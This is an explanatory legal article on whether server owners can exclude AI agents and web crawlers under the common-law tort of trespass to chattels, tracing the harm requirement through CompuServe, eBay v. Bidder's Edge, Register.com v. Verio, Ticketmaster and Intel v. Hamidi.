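# The right to exclude AI agents from private servers under common law property theories

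## Background: what the right to exclude means for a server

The right to exclude is an owner's legal power to keep other people from entering or using property. American lawyers often describe ownership as a bundle of rights, such as the rights to possess, use, sell and lend a thing, and the US Supreme Court has called exclusion one of the most essential rights in the bundle. A server is a computer that answers requests from other computers over a network. Since the late 1990s, companies that run servers have asked courts to enforce the right to exclude against senders of bulk email, programs that copy web pages and, more recently, AI agents. An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to carry out multi-step tasks, such as browsing and buying, on a person's instructions.

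Server owners have relied mainly on trespass to chattels, which covers interference with someone's movable property ("chattels") without consent. It is a tort, a civil wrong for which the victim can sue, and it comes from the common law, the rules that judges have built up case by case in England and in countries that adopted the English system. It is separate from anti-hacking statutes such as the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA).

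### How a server answers a request

*In the Mood to Exclude* (David Atkinson, 2026) describes loading a web page as a series of exchanges between machines. The visitor's program looks up the site's domain name in a directory system and gets back a numerical address. It contacts the server at that address, and the two machines trade short messages to open a connection and, on most sites, to agree on encryption. The program then sends its request, usually for a single file. The server receives the request, works out what to send, and returns the file. A browser reads the file and sends a further request for each image, style sheet and script it refers to.

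Answering a request uses resources that somebody pays for. The processor works on the request, memory holds the connection open and stores the page while the server assembles it, and the reply takes up bandwidth, the amount of data the line can carry per second. One request uses very little, so automated visitors become a burden by sending many requests quickly. The load also depends on what they request, because a ready-made page takes far less work to serve than a search through a large database. In *X Corp. v. Bright Data Ltd* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California refused to assume that a scraper, a program that automatically copies data from web pages, burdens a server more than a person with a browser does. The scraper may fetch one file where the browser fetches dozens.

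Because the steps come in order, the owner can intervene before any content leaves the machine, by refusing the connection, demanding a password or returning an error message in place of the page. Atkinson bases his legal theory on this sequence. He argues that a program that has received content is already on the site, so the question for property law should be whether the owner allowed the entry, which comes before any copying. He also notes that most website owners rent space on a server shared with many other sites, much as tenants rent flats in one building.

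Automated visitors differ in what triggers them and how much they can reach. A bulk crawler works through a list of addresses, follows the links it finds and fetches thousands or millions of pages to build a search index or gather training data for an AI model. A user-triggered fetcher collects a page because someone has asked a chatbot a question and the answer depends on that page. To the server, this looks much like a visit from a person, except that no person sees the advertisements. Atkinson cites figures from Cloudflare, a company that carries and filters traffic for many websites, that attribute 18 percent of AI crawling to search and 2 percent to user-triggered fetches. Most of the rest gathers training data.

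An agent that works inside a customer's account signs in with the customer's password, or takes over a browser in which the customer has already signed in, and then clicks, fills in forms and pays. Unlike a crawler, it can reach order histories and saved cards, and it can change information as well as read it. Legal disputes over crawlers tend to be about the volume of requests. An agent that buys one pair of shoes puts almost no load on the server, so the dispute is about permission, which the customer has given and the site owner may have refused.

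Any of these programs may identify itself with a user-agent string, a label that browsers and other programs send to servers. Crawlers may also check robots.txt, a file listing the pages on a website that automated visitors should not fetch. Neither one blocks access. A program can send an ordinary browser's label and ignore the file, and lawyers still dispute the legal consequences of doing so.

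### Land and movable property

A stranger who walks across a field without permission commits a trespass even if the field is unharmed. Courts and lawyers in the United States usually start from the Restatements, the American Law Institute's summaries of the common law. Under § 158 of the second Restatement of Torts, which The IT Law Wiki reproduces, a person who intentionally enters another's land or causes a thing to enter it is liable "irrespective of whether he thereby causes harm". If the landowner has lost nothing, the court can award nominal damages, a token sum that recognizes the wrong. An Oregon appeals court restated the rule in *Hoaglin v. Decker*, quoting a 1953 decision that presumed damage from the violation of the right itself. However, the American Bar Association's *Elements of Trespass Claim* notes that a landowner who complains of an unintentional trespass must typically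 prove harm.

Unlike a landowner, the owner of a movable thing usually can't sue over harmless interference under American law. Prosser and Keeton, in the standard American treatise on torts, found surprisingly little authority on harmless acts such as laying hands on someone else's horse or sitting in someone else's car, and what there was denied the owner a claim. The Supreme Court of California quoted them in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003) and held that in California, too, harmless interference gives no right to sue.

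History explains part of the gap. Trespass to chattels once dealt mainly with people who carried goods off. A newer tort, conversion, took over the serious cases and made the wrongdoer pay the full value of the goods. That left trespass to chattels with the minor cases, and Prosser nicknamed it the "little brother of conversion". Landowners also need to be able to sue early, because a neighbour who crosses a field for years without objection can acquire a legal right of way. The owner of a horse faces no comparable risk when strangers pat it.

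Not all authorities require proof of damage. Justice Janice Rogers Brown, dissenting in the Supreme Court of California's *Intel* decision, cited a 1991 North Carolina appeals decision that required none, as well as English textbooks. *Salmond and Heuston* treats any unauthorised touching of goods as actionable, even if it causes no harm, while *Winfield and Jolowicz* limits this to intentional touching. A crawler's operator intends it to contact the server, so under either view an English claimant might succeed against an unauthorised crawler without proving that it slowed anything down.

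American law on this point is also old, and judges still work from a 1965 text. The American Law Institute is rewriting its summary of property law, but the drafts its members had approved by 2025, as listed on the page for the *Restatement of the Law Fourth, Property*, cover trespass to land, nuisance and ejectment, not trespass to chattels.

### The elements of trespass to chattels

Sections 217 and 218 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965) define trespass to chattels. Section 217 lists the ways to commit the tort, which are taking a thing from its possessor and "using or intermeddling with" it. Section 218 lists the consequences that make the person liable. Together with the rule on consent, they require that the plaintiff had possession, that the interference was intentional and without consent, and that it caused one of four listed kinds of harm.

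**Possession.** The claim belongs to whoever controls the thing, even if someone else owns it. Someone who rents a bicycle can sue a stranger who bends its wheel, although the shop owns the bicycle. A large company that runs its own machines easily meets this requirement. A small site on a rented server has more difficulty, since the hosting company has the hardware. Atkinson treats the website itself, as represented by its domain name, as the chattel, relying on *Kremen v. Cohen* (2003), in which a federal appeals court held that a domain name is property. This extends *Kremen* a long way, because Kremen had lost all control of his name to a man who used a forged letter to get it transferred. A site owner still has full control of the name when a crawler loads the site's pages.

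Comment e to § 217 defines physical intermeddling as "intentionally bringing about a physical contact with the chattel". Someone who deliberately leans on a parked motorbike is therefore intermeddling, even without intending any damage, but someone who stumbles against it is not. The word "physical" is harder to apply to computers, because a request arrives as an electrical signal. In *CompuServe Incorporated v. Cyber Promotions, Inc.* (1997), a case about bulk email, Judge James Graham accepted that signals are tangible enough. He relied on a California decision about people who had used an automated dialler to hunt for telephone access codes. In 2024 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described it as well established that traffic across a privately owned server can interfere with a property interest.

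**No consent.** An owner can consent silently and can later withdraw that consent. A café that leaves newspapers on a rack consents to customers reading them, but the manager can tell a customer to stop. Graham applied similar reasoning to email. A company that connects its mail system to the internet gives everyone "at least a tacit invitation" to use it, and the invitation ended for this sender when an employee told him that he could not use the equipment. Public websites extend a similar invitation, so whether a program has consent depends largely on what counts as telling it to stay out.

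**Harm.** Under § 218 the plaintiff must fit within one of these:

- The defendant dispossesses the plaintiff, for instance by wheeling the bicycle away. Here no further damage is necessary.
- The thing loses condition, quality or value. Scratching a car is the plain case. The Restatement's commentary also has a person using someone else's toothbrush, which leaves the brush in working order and worthless to its owner.
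- The possessor loses the use of the thing for a substantial time, as when a stranger runs his own jobs on a workshop's lathe all afternoon while the owner stands waiting. The time must be long enough that one can estimate the loss. An Arizona court found a two-minute search of a truck too short.
- Someone suffers bodily harm, or the interference damages another thing in which the possessor has a legal interest. A man slaps a horse and it throws its rider.

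The list can decide a case, as it did in New Hampshire in *Glidden v. Szybiak* (1949). A child sued over an injury from a dog, and the defendants argued that she could not recover because she had been committing a trespass against the dog at the time by pulling its ears. The court rejected the defence, finding no trespass because nobody had shown that the ear-pulling harmed the dog.

Server disputes rarely involve dispossession or bodily injury. They usually concern impairment and loss of use, and the meaning of "value" is the most open to argument. Atkinson contends that AI companies reduce a website's value when their chatbots answer questions from its pages and readers stop visiting, even if the server runs perfectly. He relies on the commentary behind the toothbrush example, but his argument is weak on the link between the contact and the loss. The toothbrush loses its value because a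 stranger has used it, whereas a website loses readers because of what a company later does with the text. The website would lose just as many readers if the company had taken the same text from someone else's copy.

### Self-help

Under § 218, an owner cannot recover nominal damages for harmless meddling, but may still stop it. Comment e treats the possessor's privilege "to use reasonable force to protect his possession against even harmless interference" as enough protection for the interest in being left alone. If a passer-by starts fiddling with someone's bicycle, for example, the owner can push the hand away without proving damage. Denying nominal damages also keeps courts out of disputes over trivial sums.

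Server owners defend their property with software. They block the IP addresses that unwanted traffic comes from, set rate limits, which cap the number of requests a visitor may send in a given period, put up CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to tell people from programs, or require an account. In *X Corp. v. Bright Data*, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed a social media company's trespass claim against a scraping firm but said that the law generally allows such measures. An owner may therefore lawfully shut out a visitor whom the owner could not successfully sue, and most exclusion on the web happens this way, without going to court. The privilege to use these measures covers defence only. An owner who retaliated by crashing the crawler operator's computers would also be committing a trespass, and probably a crime.

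The reasoning of comment e carries over only partly to machines. In some respects a server's owner is better placed than the owner of a horse. A filter runs all night, costs little per request and hurts nobody, and Graham thought that owners should exhaust reasonable technical measures before going to court. But the comment assumes that the owner can see someone touching the horse and stop them. CompuServe had installed filters, and the bulk mailer got past them by falsifying the origin of its messages. A scraper can route its requests through proxy servers, which hide where the traffic comes from, and the court in *X Corp.* found no general duty to identify oneself by a particular address. Atkinson complains that the owner has to close every gap because a scraper needs to find only one.

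Justice Brown objected in *Intel* that a rule of this kind makes an owner's rights depend on the owner's power to enforce them. She had a point where blocking has failed, but a failed block does not prove harm. A court that gives a remedy to every owner whose filters fail has in effect dropped the harm requirement for determined visitors. Graham counted evasion in the owner's favour, but he also had evidence of a strained system, so his decision does not settle how much weight evasion carries on its own.

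### Damages and injunctions

A plaintiff who wins can ask for damages, an injunction (a court order to stop), or both. Damages for trespass to chattels cover the plaintiff's actual loss from the property being impaired or unavailable. If a crawler took up one percent of a server's capacity for a month, the damages might be less than the legal fee for a single letter. Anyone who disobeys an injunction risks fines or jail for contempt of court. Intel gave up its claim for damages and asked only for an injunction against further emails.

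Owners have several reasons to prefer the order. It covers future requests as well as past ones, and it binds a visitor who has learned to evade the filters. It also has commercial value. X Corp. sells access to its data by subscription, and such a company can charge much more if it can get a court to block free access.

A plaintiff who wants an injunction must ordinarily show a threat of irreparable injury, meaning harm that money could not adequately repair. The Supreme Court of California pointed out that this applies even to trespass to land, a tort that requires no damage. In dissent, Brown cited *Mendelson v. McCabe* (1904), in which a man with permission to cross a ranch kept leaving the gates open. The rancher got an injunction without alleging actual damage, because otherwise he would have had to bring endless petty lawsuits. The majority read the case more narrowly, as one about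 repeated trespass on land that could become a permanent right. The argument from petty lawsuits seems to fit crawlers rather well, since they return daily and each visit causes the server's owner almost no loss. But the argument requires a recurring wrong, and in most states repeated contact with a chattel is not actionable without harm.

Many of the leading rulings, including *CompuServe*, concern preliminary injunctions, which are orders that stop the conduct while the lawsuit is pending. To grant one, a judge decides whether the plaintiff will probably win, usually based on written statements. These rulings carry less weight than final judgments because the evidence of harm has not been tested at trial.

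### Neither land nor an ordinary object

A server does not fit neatly into this scheme. It is movable property, but the law of chattels developed around objects such as horses and cars, which strangers have no reason to touch and which one person generally uses at a time. The owner of a web server connects it to a public network so that thousands of strangers can contact it at once, and each contact uses a little capacity and leaves no lasting effect. A server also resembles land in some ways: it stays at a known address, people talk of visiting it, and its owner often cares more about who comes in than about wear and tear. Under the rule for land, the owner would have a claim over every unwanted request, including harmless ones, even though the network works because machines contact each other without asking first. The rule for chattels gives the owner no claim until something slows down,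 breaks or loses value, even against a visitor who has been told to leave and returns under a false identity.

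## CompuServe v. Cyber Promotions and eBay v. Bidder's Edge: server load becomes trespass

Judge Graham relied on a California Court of Appeal decision, *Thrifty-Tel, Inc. v. Bezenek* (1996), when he treated electronic signals as physical contact in *CompuServe*. Thrifty-Tel was a small long-distance carrier that connected a call only if the phone sent the right access code and a six-digit authorization code. Two teenage brothers who wanted free calls learned an access code from a friend and used the family computer to hunt for an authorization code. In November 1991 they and some friends made about 160 calls, guessing by hand. In February 1992 one brother ran a program for six or seven hours that placed more than 1,300 calls, and some of Thrifty-Tel's customers could not get a line.

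The trial judge held the parents liable for conversion and fraud. The appeal judges were unsure that conversion could cover something as intangible as a code, so they upheld liability as trespass to chattels instead. In a footnote they traced how courts had relaxed the old requirement of touching, first for dust and later for microscopic particles and smoke, and concluded that the brothers' signals were "sufficiently tangible". They also noted there that the state's supreme court had hinted that things like sound waves would count as a trespass only if they caused damage and did more than impede the owner's use.

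The appeal judges then overturned the $33,720 award because Thrifty-Tel had calculated it from its own price list, which set a charge of $2,880 a day for unauthorised use, and had offered no evidence of actual loss. The company could recover nothing for the February calls because it had traced the November calls to the Bezeneks' house but never contacted the parents. Judges in the later server cases relied far more on the footnote about signals than on the ruling on proof of loss.

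### CompuServe and the bulk mailer

CompuServe sold online access and email to about five million people. Cyber Promotions, whose president was Sanford Wallace, sent advertisements to hundreds of thousands of addresses at a time, many of them CompuServe subscribers'. Nobody charged Wallace per message, but CompuServe's machines had to process and store every copy, and its subscribers, who paid by the minute or hour, spent money opening and deleting them. After CompuServe told Wallace to stop, his company sent more. It got past CompuServe's filters by putting false sender addresses on its messages and making its servers look like somebody else's.

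The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Ohio issued a temporary order against the mailings in October 1996 and a preliminary injunction in February 1997. Cyber Promotions had argued that it was liable only if it carried off, damaged or substantially interfered with CompuServe's computers. Judge Graham answered that dispossession is only one of the harms listed in § 218 of the Restatement, and he found two others.

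One harm was to the value of CompuServe's machines. Michael Mangino, a CompuServe software developer, swore that mass mailings placed "a tremendous burden" on the equipment. False return addresses added to the burden because the computers stored undeliverable messages and kept trying to send them back to addresses that did not exist. Graham reasoned that the equipment was valuable to CompuServe only to the extent that it could serve subscribers. Wallace's mail took up disk space and processing power that subscribers could no longer use, so the equipment had lost value even though it was not physically damaged.

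Graham cited no percentage and no record of a slowdown when he discussed this harm. Mangino's statement concerned the mass mailings CompuServe received from all senders, and Graham did not separate out Cyber Promotions' share. To that extent, he was already counting the combined effect of many senders against one of them.

The other harm was to CompuServe's goodwill. In November 1996 the company received about 9,970 complaints about junk email, compared with roughly 200 the year before. About fifty a day, or 15 percent of the total, named Cyber Promotions. Many subscribers had cancelled their accounts. Graham held that the loss of reputation fell under the last item in § 218, harm to something in which the possessor has a legally protected interest. This is the more doubtful half of his ruling. Subscribers were angry about advertisements they had not asked for and had to pay to read, and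 they would have been nearly as angry if the messages had taken up no noticeable disk space. If that anger is enough, an owner can sue over any message that customers dislike. Graham's view is more plausible because email was the service CompuServe sold, so a cluttered mailbox was a worse product.

Cyber Promotions also argued that a company that chooses to connect to the internet cannot complain when people use the connection. Graham compared this to saying that a shop open to the public can never ask anyone to leave, which is not the law in Ohio. CompuServe had posted a policy online that barred unsolicited bulk email, but he doubted that a statement "merely posted at some location on the network" gives outsiders enough notice, so he relied on the fact that Wallace actually knew he was unwelcome.

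The judge also considered whether CompuServe was a public utility, since people have a legal privilege to make reasonable use of a utility's equipment. He concluded that it was not, because email was not essential to society, only a minority of people had the means to use it, and customers could easily switch providers. The first two reasons are weaker today, but the third still applies to most websites.

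### eBay and Bidder's Edge

Three years later, in *eBay, Inc. v. Bidder's Edge, Inc.* (2000), Judge Ronald Whyte of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California applied the same tort to a program that read public web pages. That court dismissed X Corp.'s claim against Bright Data in 2024.

eBay, the auction site, had more than seven million registered users, who ran about ten million searches a day. Bidder's Edge had 22 employees. Its website, which opened in November 1998, let a buyer search many auction sites at once, and by March 2000 it listed over five million items from more than a hundred sites. About 69 percent of the items came from eBay, and Bidder's Edge estimated that it would lose a third of its users without them.

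In early 1998 eBay let Bidder's Edge list its auctions of Beanie Babies and Furbies, which are collectable toys. In April 1999 it agreed orally to let Bidder's Edge crawl the whole site for 90 days while the companies negotiated a licence. The talks failed mainly because they disagreed about how Bidder's Edge should collect the data. eBay wanted Bidder's Edge to query its site only when a Bidder's Edge user ran a search, as a user-triggered fetcher does today, because this would reduce the load and keep the listings accurate. Bidder's Edge insisted on what would now be called a bulk crawler, which would crawl eBay repeatedly to maintain a separate database, because this made searches faster and let it alert users when something happened in an auction.

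In late August or early September 1999 eBay asked Bidder's Edge to stop listing its auctions, and it did. In October Bidder's Edge found that other aggregators, sites that combine listings from many auctions, were still including eBay, and on November 2 it announced that it had resumed listing eBay's auctions. eBay replied a week later with a letter that called the crawling a trespass and offered a licence. When they again failed to agree, eBay began blocking the IP addresses it thought the crawler was using, 169 of them by the end of the month. Bidder's Edge switched to a rotating set of proxy servers. Blocking those too would have risked shutting out real customers who used the same proxies. eBay sued on December 10.

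Both sides accepted that the crawler made about 100,000 requests a day. They disagreed on what share of eBay's traffic that was.

| | eBay's figure | Bidder's Edge's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Share of requests | up to 1.53%, in parts of October and November 1999 | no more than 1.11% |
| Share of data sent | up to 1.10%, in the same periods | no more than 0.70% |
| Share of requests on February 20, 2000 | 0.74% | none recorded |
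| Share of data sent on February 20, 2000 | 0.61% | none recorded |

These figures are shares of traffic, not capacity. A crawler that makes one percent of the requests to a half-idle server does not slow it for other users. Whyte recorded no figure for eBay's spare capacity. When asked, one witness knew of no complaints from eBay users about slowdowns caused by aggregators.

eBay said it could have linked its outages to the crawler if Bidder's Edge had not wiped the server logs. Bidder's Edge had reformatted the drives in mid-December 1999, just after the suit began, and blamed hardware failures. Whyte agreed that this might count against it at trial, but he would not presume harm on that basis.

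### How a small load led to an injunction

Whyte rejected most of eBay's arguments about harm before he granted the injunction. eBay had claimed between $45,323 and $61,804 for ten months of crawling, based on Bidder's Edge's proportional share of the cost of running eBay's whole system at the crawler's peak level of use. Whyte found that eBay had not shown that the crawler increased its costs, and noted that California law allows recovery only for actual harm. He set aside the claim that inaccurate listings damaged eBay's reputation because eBay had not asked for a remedy for that harm, such as a disclaimer. In a footnote he called the motion partly a "tactical effort to increase the strength of its license negotiating position".

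eBay also compared the crawler to an army of 100,000 robots marching into a competitor's shop every day to check prices. Whyte thought the comparison inappropriate. To match the facts, the robots would have to be fewer than two in every hundred visitors, get in nobody's way and be invisible, and there would then be a fair argument that they threatened no irreparable harm.

Whyte was persuaded by the argument that if Bidder's Edge could go on crawling, other aggregators would start, and together they could slow eBay's system, make it unavailable or destroy data. eBay's experts mostly raised this as a question. One asked what would happen if 30 or 40 companies adopted the same business model. Another asked what a hundred crawlers would do if one used one percent of eBay's resources. A third asserted that "only a few more such companies" would overwhelm eBay. Whyte concluded that refusing the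 injunction would encourage more crawling, which would probably do irreparable harm. Under the rule that federal courts in California then followed, a plaintiff with a strong case needed to show only a possibility of such harm. The US Supreme Court rejected that standard in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), and a plaintiff must now show that irreparable harm is likely.

Whyte supported this by pointing to the right to exclude. Patent courts had presumed irreparable harm from continuing infringement because a patent is a right to exclude others, and he thought that right was just as fundamental to owning personal property. Without an injunction, a trespasser could in effect give itself a licence for as long as it kept the lawsuit going. He admitted there was little authority for enjoining a continuing trespass to chattels, so he drew on land law. If eBay ran a physical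 auction house with limited seating, he wrote, it could reserve the seats for people who intended to bid.

In deciding whether eBay would probably win at trial, Whyte first considered consent. Bidder's Edge argued that nobody can trespass on a public website. Whyte answered that the servers were "private property, conditional access to which eBay grants the public", and that eBay had repeatedly told Bidder's Edge it had no permission. He also counted the proxies against Bidder's Edge, because it used them only to get around eBay's refusal.

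Harm was the difficult element, and the court found it in the use of eBay's servers. However small the crawler's share of their capacity, Bidder's Edge had deprived eBay of that portion of its property. The court wrote, "The law recognizes no such right to use another's personal property." It added that a contrary ruling would probably encourage other aggregators to crawl eBay's site, and that California law did not require eBay to wait for a disaster before seeking relief.

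Bidder's Edge said that losing access would cut its listings by two thirds and its value from $80 million to $70 million. Whyte gave this little weight, reasoning that a business that depends on infringing someone's property can't complain when it has to stop. He declined to say whether the public would benefit more from more open access to information or from stronger property rights. His order barred Bidder's Edge from using any automated program to copy any part of the auction database without written permission, and required eBay to post a $2 million bond in case the injunction proved wrongful. Bidder's Edge could still collect the listings by hand.

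### Testing the argument from imitators

Whyte used the prediction about other aggregators twice, and it is much better as a reason for an injunction than as proof of a tort. A judge deciding whether to grant an injunction naturally considers what will happen without one. Bidder's Edge's own conduct also gave the prediction some support, since it had resumed crawling after it saw competitors listing eBay's auctions.

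The prediction is also difficult to apply to small loads. Suppose fifty crawlers each account for one percent of a server's traffic, and together they bring it down. Each operator can correctly say that the server would have handled its crawler alone. If a court considers each defendant separately, the owner may lose every case even though the harm is plain.

The tort depends on whether this defendant's contact impaired the machine. Potential imitators that had not yet written a crawler had impaired nothing, and Bidder's Edge didn't control them. Judge Whyte said in a footnote that he was not deciding whether the fear of imitators would justify an injunction for a plaintiff with a weaker trespass claim. So the injunction depended on eBay's having a strong trespass claim, but the fear of imitators was part of what made the claim strong. Without that fear, the claim rests on the proposition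 that any use of capacity deprives the owner of part of the machine.

The proposition that use is itself harm is too broad, because every request uses some capacity, including a single visit by a person with a browser. It would make every unwanted visit harmful and give a server the same protection as land. Judge Whyte had just quoted the Restatement's comment on harmless meddling with a chattel, but on his reasoning it's hard to see what would count as harmless meddling with a server.

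The experts' numbers were also weak evidence. At eBay's highest figure, 40 companies like Bidder's Edge would add about 61 percent to eBay's traffic. At Bidder's Edge's figure, 30 would add about a third. Either increase might be serious, depending on eBay's spare capacity, which nobody quantified. Four more crawlers would add about six percent even at eBay's figure, enough to bring down only a system already close to its limit. eBay's own measurements show that Bidder's Edge's share of traffic had fallen by February 2000.

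eBay would have had a stronger case if it had shown how many aggregators were crawling its site or about to, and how close their combined traffic came to slowing its pages. Some of that evidence may have existed, since eBay had licensed a limited number of aggregators on condition that they followed its terms. Bidder's Edge argued that the licences showed crawling was harmless. Whyte replied that an owner may ration a limited resource without agreeing to serve everyone. That seems right, but it suggests a narrower order. He could have capped the number of requests Bidder's Edge sent, or restricted it to the on-demand searches eBay had asked for in the negotiations. Instead he left eBay free to refuse automated copying at any volume.

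Lawyers writing for the law firm Hogan Lovells called the type and extent of harm the most provocative points in the *eBay* analysis. In *Oyster Software v. Forms Processing* (2001), covered in the Society for Computers and Law's *Trespass on the Web*, another judge of the same federal court considered a robot that had copied metatags, the descriptive labels in a page's code. The robot's load was negligible, but the judge let the trespass claim go ahead, reading *eBay* to require only that the defendant had used the plaintiff's computer.

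### Register.com v. Verio

The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York went as far in *Register.com, Inc. v. Verio, Inc.* (2000). Register.com sold domain names. Its agreement with ICANN, the private body that administers the domain name system, required it to publish its customers' contact details in a free database called WHOIS, which anyone could query one name at a time. Verio sold web hosting and wanted to reach people who had just registered a name. Each day its robot downloaded the list of registered domains, compared it with the previous day's to find the new ones, and queried the registrars' databases for the owners' details, which Verio's sales staff used to contact them.

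Robert Gardos, Register.com's vice president for technology, estimated that Verio's robot used 2.3 percent of the company's system resources. Questioning by Verio's lawyers showed that he had measured neither the system's capacity nor the robot's share of it, and that his numbers were "all rough estimates". Judge Barbara Jones accepted that this had "thoroughly undercut" the figure but still ruled for Register.com. She held that "mere possessory interference" was enough, and Verio did not deny that its robot occupied some capacity. She quoted Whyte's passage on depriving the owner of a portion of its property.

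Jones had somewhat better evidence than Whyte of the danger of overload. Verio's internal documents showed that it knew its queries could slow the registrars' databases and even overload them, and that it had considered disguising where the queries came from. A Verio witness saw no need to limit how many other companies harvested the same data. But Register.com's posted terms did not clearly forbid the robot. Jones held that Verio knew it was unwelcome no later than the day Register.com sued, so the lawsuit itself could serve as notice to stay out.

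The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit affirmed in *Register.com, Inc. v. Verio, Inc.* (2004). Judge Pierre Leval wrote that the district court had found that the robots consumed "a significant portion" of Register.com's capacity, and that if others followed Verio the system "would be overtaxed and would crash". District Judge Jones had found neither. She had rejected the only estimate of the robot's share and written that the system could crash if the strain grew large enough, though she did call it highly probable that others would use similar robots. An appeal court reviewing a preliminary injunction gives the trial judge wide latitude, so the Second Circuit could affirm without endorsing her view of harm. Still, anyone who reads only the appeal decision will think Register.com proved much more than it did.

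A third judge, Fred Parker, heard the appeal but died before the court decided it. He had been drafting an opinion to affirm, but changed his mind and would have overturned most of the injunction. His colleagues published his draft as an appendix. He would have kept the ban on unauthorised robots, chiefly because Jones had found a strong likelihood of irreparable harm, but he noted that the chattel is the computer, not its capacity, which describes how much work it can do. This weakens Whyte's claim that a crawler takes away part of the owner's property, since a request leaves the whole machine in place and makes it do slightly more work.

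Parker also rejected Register.com's claim under the CFAA, which at the time required $5,000 of damage or loss. Jones had counted the cost of a crash that might happen if others copied Verio, but Parker found nothing in the record to suggest that Register.com had suffered any such loss. Although he considered future imitators when deciding whether to stop the robots, he would not count the damage they might cause toward the $5,000.

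### Ticketmaster v. Tickets.com

A federal judge in Los Angeles, Harry Hupp, had meanwhile refused to follow *eBay* in Ticketmaster's suit against Tickets.com. Tickets.com listed events and, where Ticketmaster sold the tickets, linked directly to the relevant page on Ticketmaster's site. It collected the event details with crawlers. According to Internet Library, a digest of internet cases, the program held a copy of each Ticketmaster page for 10 to 15 seconds, extracted the facts and discarded the rest. Tickets.com then displayed the facts in its own format.

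In March 2000, two months before Whyte's ruling, Hupp dismissed Ticketmaster's first trespass claim. A note from the law firm WilmerHale quotes his remark that it is hard to see how entering a public website could be a trespass, "since all are invited to enter". He also held that federal copyright law preempted the claim because it duplicated rights that only copyright law can grant. Whyte disagreed about preemption. eBay's claim concerned the use of its computers, regardless of what Bidder's Edge did with the listings, and copyright law gives nobody a right to keep others off a machine.

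Ticketmaster then asked for a preliminary injunction, which the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California denied on August 10, 2000. Hupp now had the *eBay* decision to consider and took the trespass theory more seriously. According to InternetNews, he wrote that the trespass and copyright theories "may well prove decisive at trial". But he required either physical harm to the computer or "some obstruction of its basic function", and Ticketmaster had shown neither. Tickets.com's use was very small and did not interfere with Ticketmaster's business. Hupp accepted that the combined traffic of many such companies might interfere, but at this stage he saw no sign that others were about to join in. The Society for Computers and Law's account attributes the different outcomes to the evidence of damage, and adds that linking to a page is less invasive than sending crawlers to copy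 it. The second point does not explain much, because Tickets.com sent crawlers too.

By 2003 Ticketmaster had narrowed its case to contract, copyright and trespass, according to the digital rights group EFF, and Tickets.com asked Judge Hupp to reject all three claims without a trial. In March he rejected the trespass claim. He reasoned that a spider does not physically injure a computer, so the owner must have evidence that it made the computer less useful, and Ticketmaster had produced none. He said he disagreed with the district judges who had treated the mere use of a spider on a public website as enough harm. Three months later, the Supreme Court of California also required proof of injury in *Intel v. Hamidi*.

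Ticketmaster kept its contract claim. Its site's terms restricted commercial use, and Hupp held that a company that knows of such terms and continues to use the site may have agreed to them. Internet Library reports that there was evidence Tickets.com knew of the terms.

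## Intel v. Hamidi: no claim without harm

The Supreme Court of California settled the disagreement between Judges Whyte and Hupp, at least for California, in a case that did not involve a crawler. Kourosh Kenneth Hamidi was an engineer whom Intel, the chip maker, had fired. He and others formed Former and Current Employees of Intel (FACE-Intel), and over 21 months he sent six mass emails to Intel staff at their work addresses. The emails criticised Intel's employment practices, warned staff that their careers were at risk and suggested that they consider other employers. Each mailing went to thousands of addresses, as many as 35,000 by the group's own account. Hamidi offered to remove anyone who asked from the list, and Intel had no evidence that he ever failed to do so.

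Hamidi said he had compiled his list from an Intel directory on a floppy disk that somebody sent him anonymously. Intel's managers investigated and concluded that nobody had breached the company's security. Intel blocked some of the emails, but Hamidi got others through by sending them from different computers. In March 1998 Intel demanded in writing that he stop. He replied that FACE-Intel had a right to communicate with willing employees, and in September he sent another mailing.

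Intel offered no evidence that the emails had damaged its computers, slowed them or made them more expensive to run. It did show that many employees had asked a company official to stop the messages, and that technical staff had spent time trying to block them.

Intel sued for trespass to chattels and nuisance, then dropped the nuisance claim and its demand for damages. The trial judge ruled for Intel without a trial and permanently barred Hamidi from sending "unsolicited e-mail to addresses on Intel's computer systems". In *Intel Corp. v. Hamidi* (2001), the California Court of Appeal upheld the order by two votes to one, remarking that judges may change an old rule if it makes no sense for a new technology. Justice Morrison wrote that Hamidi had "repeatedly flooded" Intel's email system. The majority held that Intel could get an injunction without proving any injury to its property, because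 Hamidi was using that property to disrupt its business. Justice Kolkey dissented, and the Supreme Court of California adopted much of his reasoning when it reversed the decision on June 30, 2003.

The vote was four to three. Two of the seven judges were sitting temporarily from the Court of Appeal, one on each side, so only three permanent justices supported a ruling that judges still apply to crawlers.

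### What Intel had to prove

Justice Kathryn Werdegar wrote for the majority that using someone's property without permission may be a technical trespass, but the owner can sue only if it causes one of the harms listed in § 218 of the Restatement. Hamidi had not taken Intel's computers, physically damaged them or injured anyone, so Intel had to show that he had impaired the computers' condition, quality or value, or deprived the company of their use for a substantial time.

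The emails briefly occupied some of Intel's processors and storage, but Werdegar held that Intel had to show "some measurable loss" from the use of its system. Intel argued that it wanted only to prevent future injury, but she responded that an injunction still requires a threat of injury.

Intel's main argument was that its employees had lost working time reading and discussing the emails. Werdegar held that the content of the emails caused the distraction and that the computers had worked as designed, just as an unpleasant letter does not damage the mailbox. She described Intel's theory with the law professor Dan Burk's phrase "impairment by content." Under that theory, an unwelcome phone call would be a trespass to the telephone. Intel also could not treat its employees' time as its property, since employees are not chattels. People injured by the content of a message can sue for other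 torts, such as defamation or interference with a contract.

Part of this reasoning applies only to messages. A website owner objects to a crawler because it takes pages, and no employee reads anything the crawler sends. But the requirement of a measurable loss applies to any contact with a computer, so it is an obstacle to a claim against a crawler that does not slow the computer down.

### Why the cost of prevention does not count

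Intel also pointed to the hours its staff had spent trying to block the emails. The majority adopted Kolkey's answer that this reasoning is circular, because the injury has to come from the tort itself, not from the effort to prevent it. Suppose the owner of a parked car hires a guard to stop people touching it, and sues to recover the guard's wages from someone who touched it. If the wages counted as harm, an owner could turn any harmless contact into a tort by spending money to prevent it.

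Justice Richard Mosk argued in dissent that some of Intel's spending went toward injuries that had already happened, rather than preventing future ones. That distinction is fair, since the cost of restoring a crashed database is a consequence of the crash. But Intel's earlier injuries were distraction and lost staff time, which the majority had already rejected as grounds for the claim, so his objection succeeds only if the majority was wrong about those injuries.

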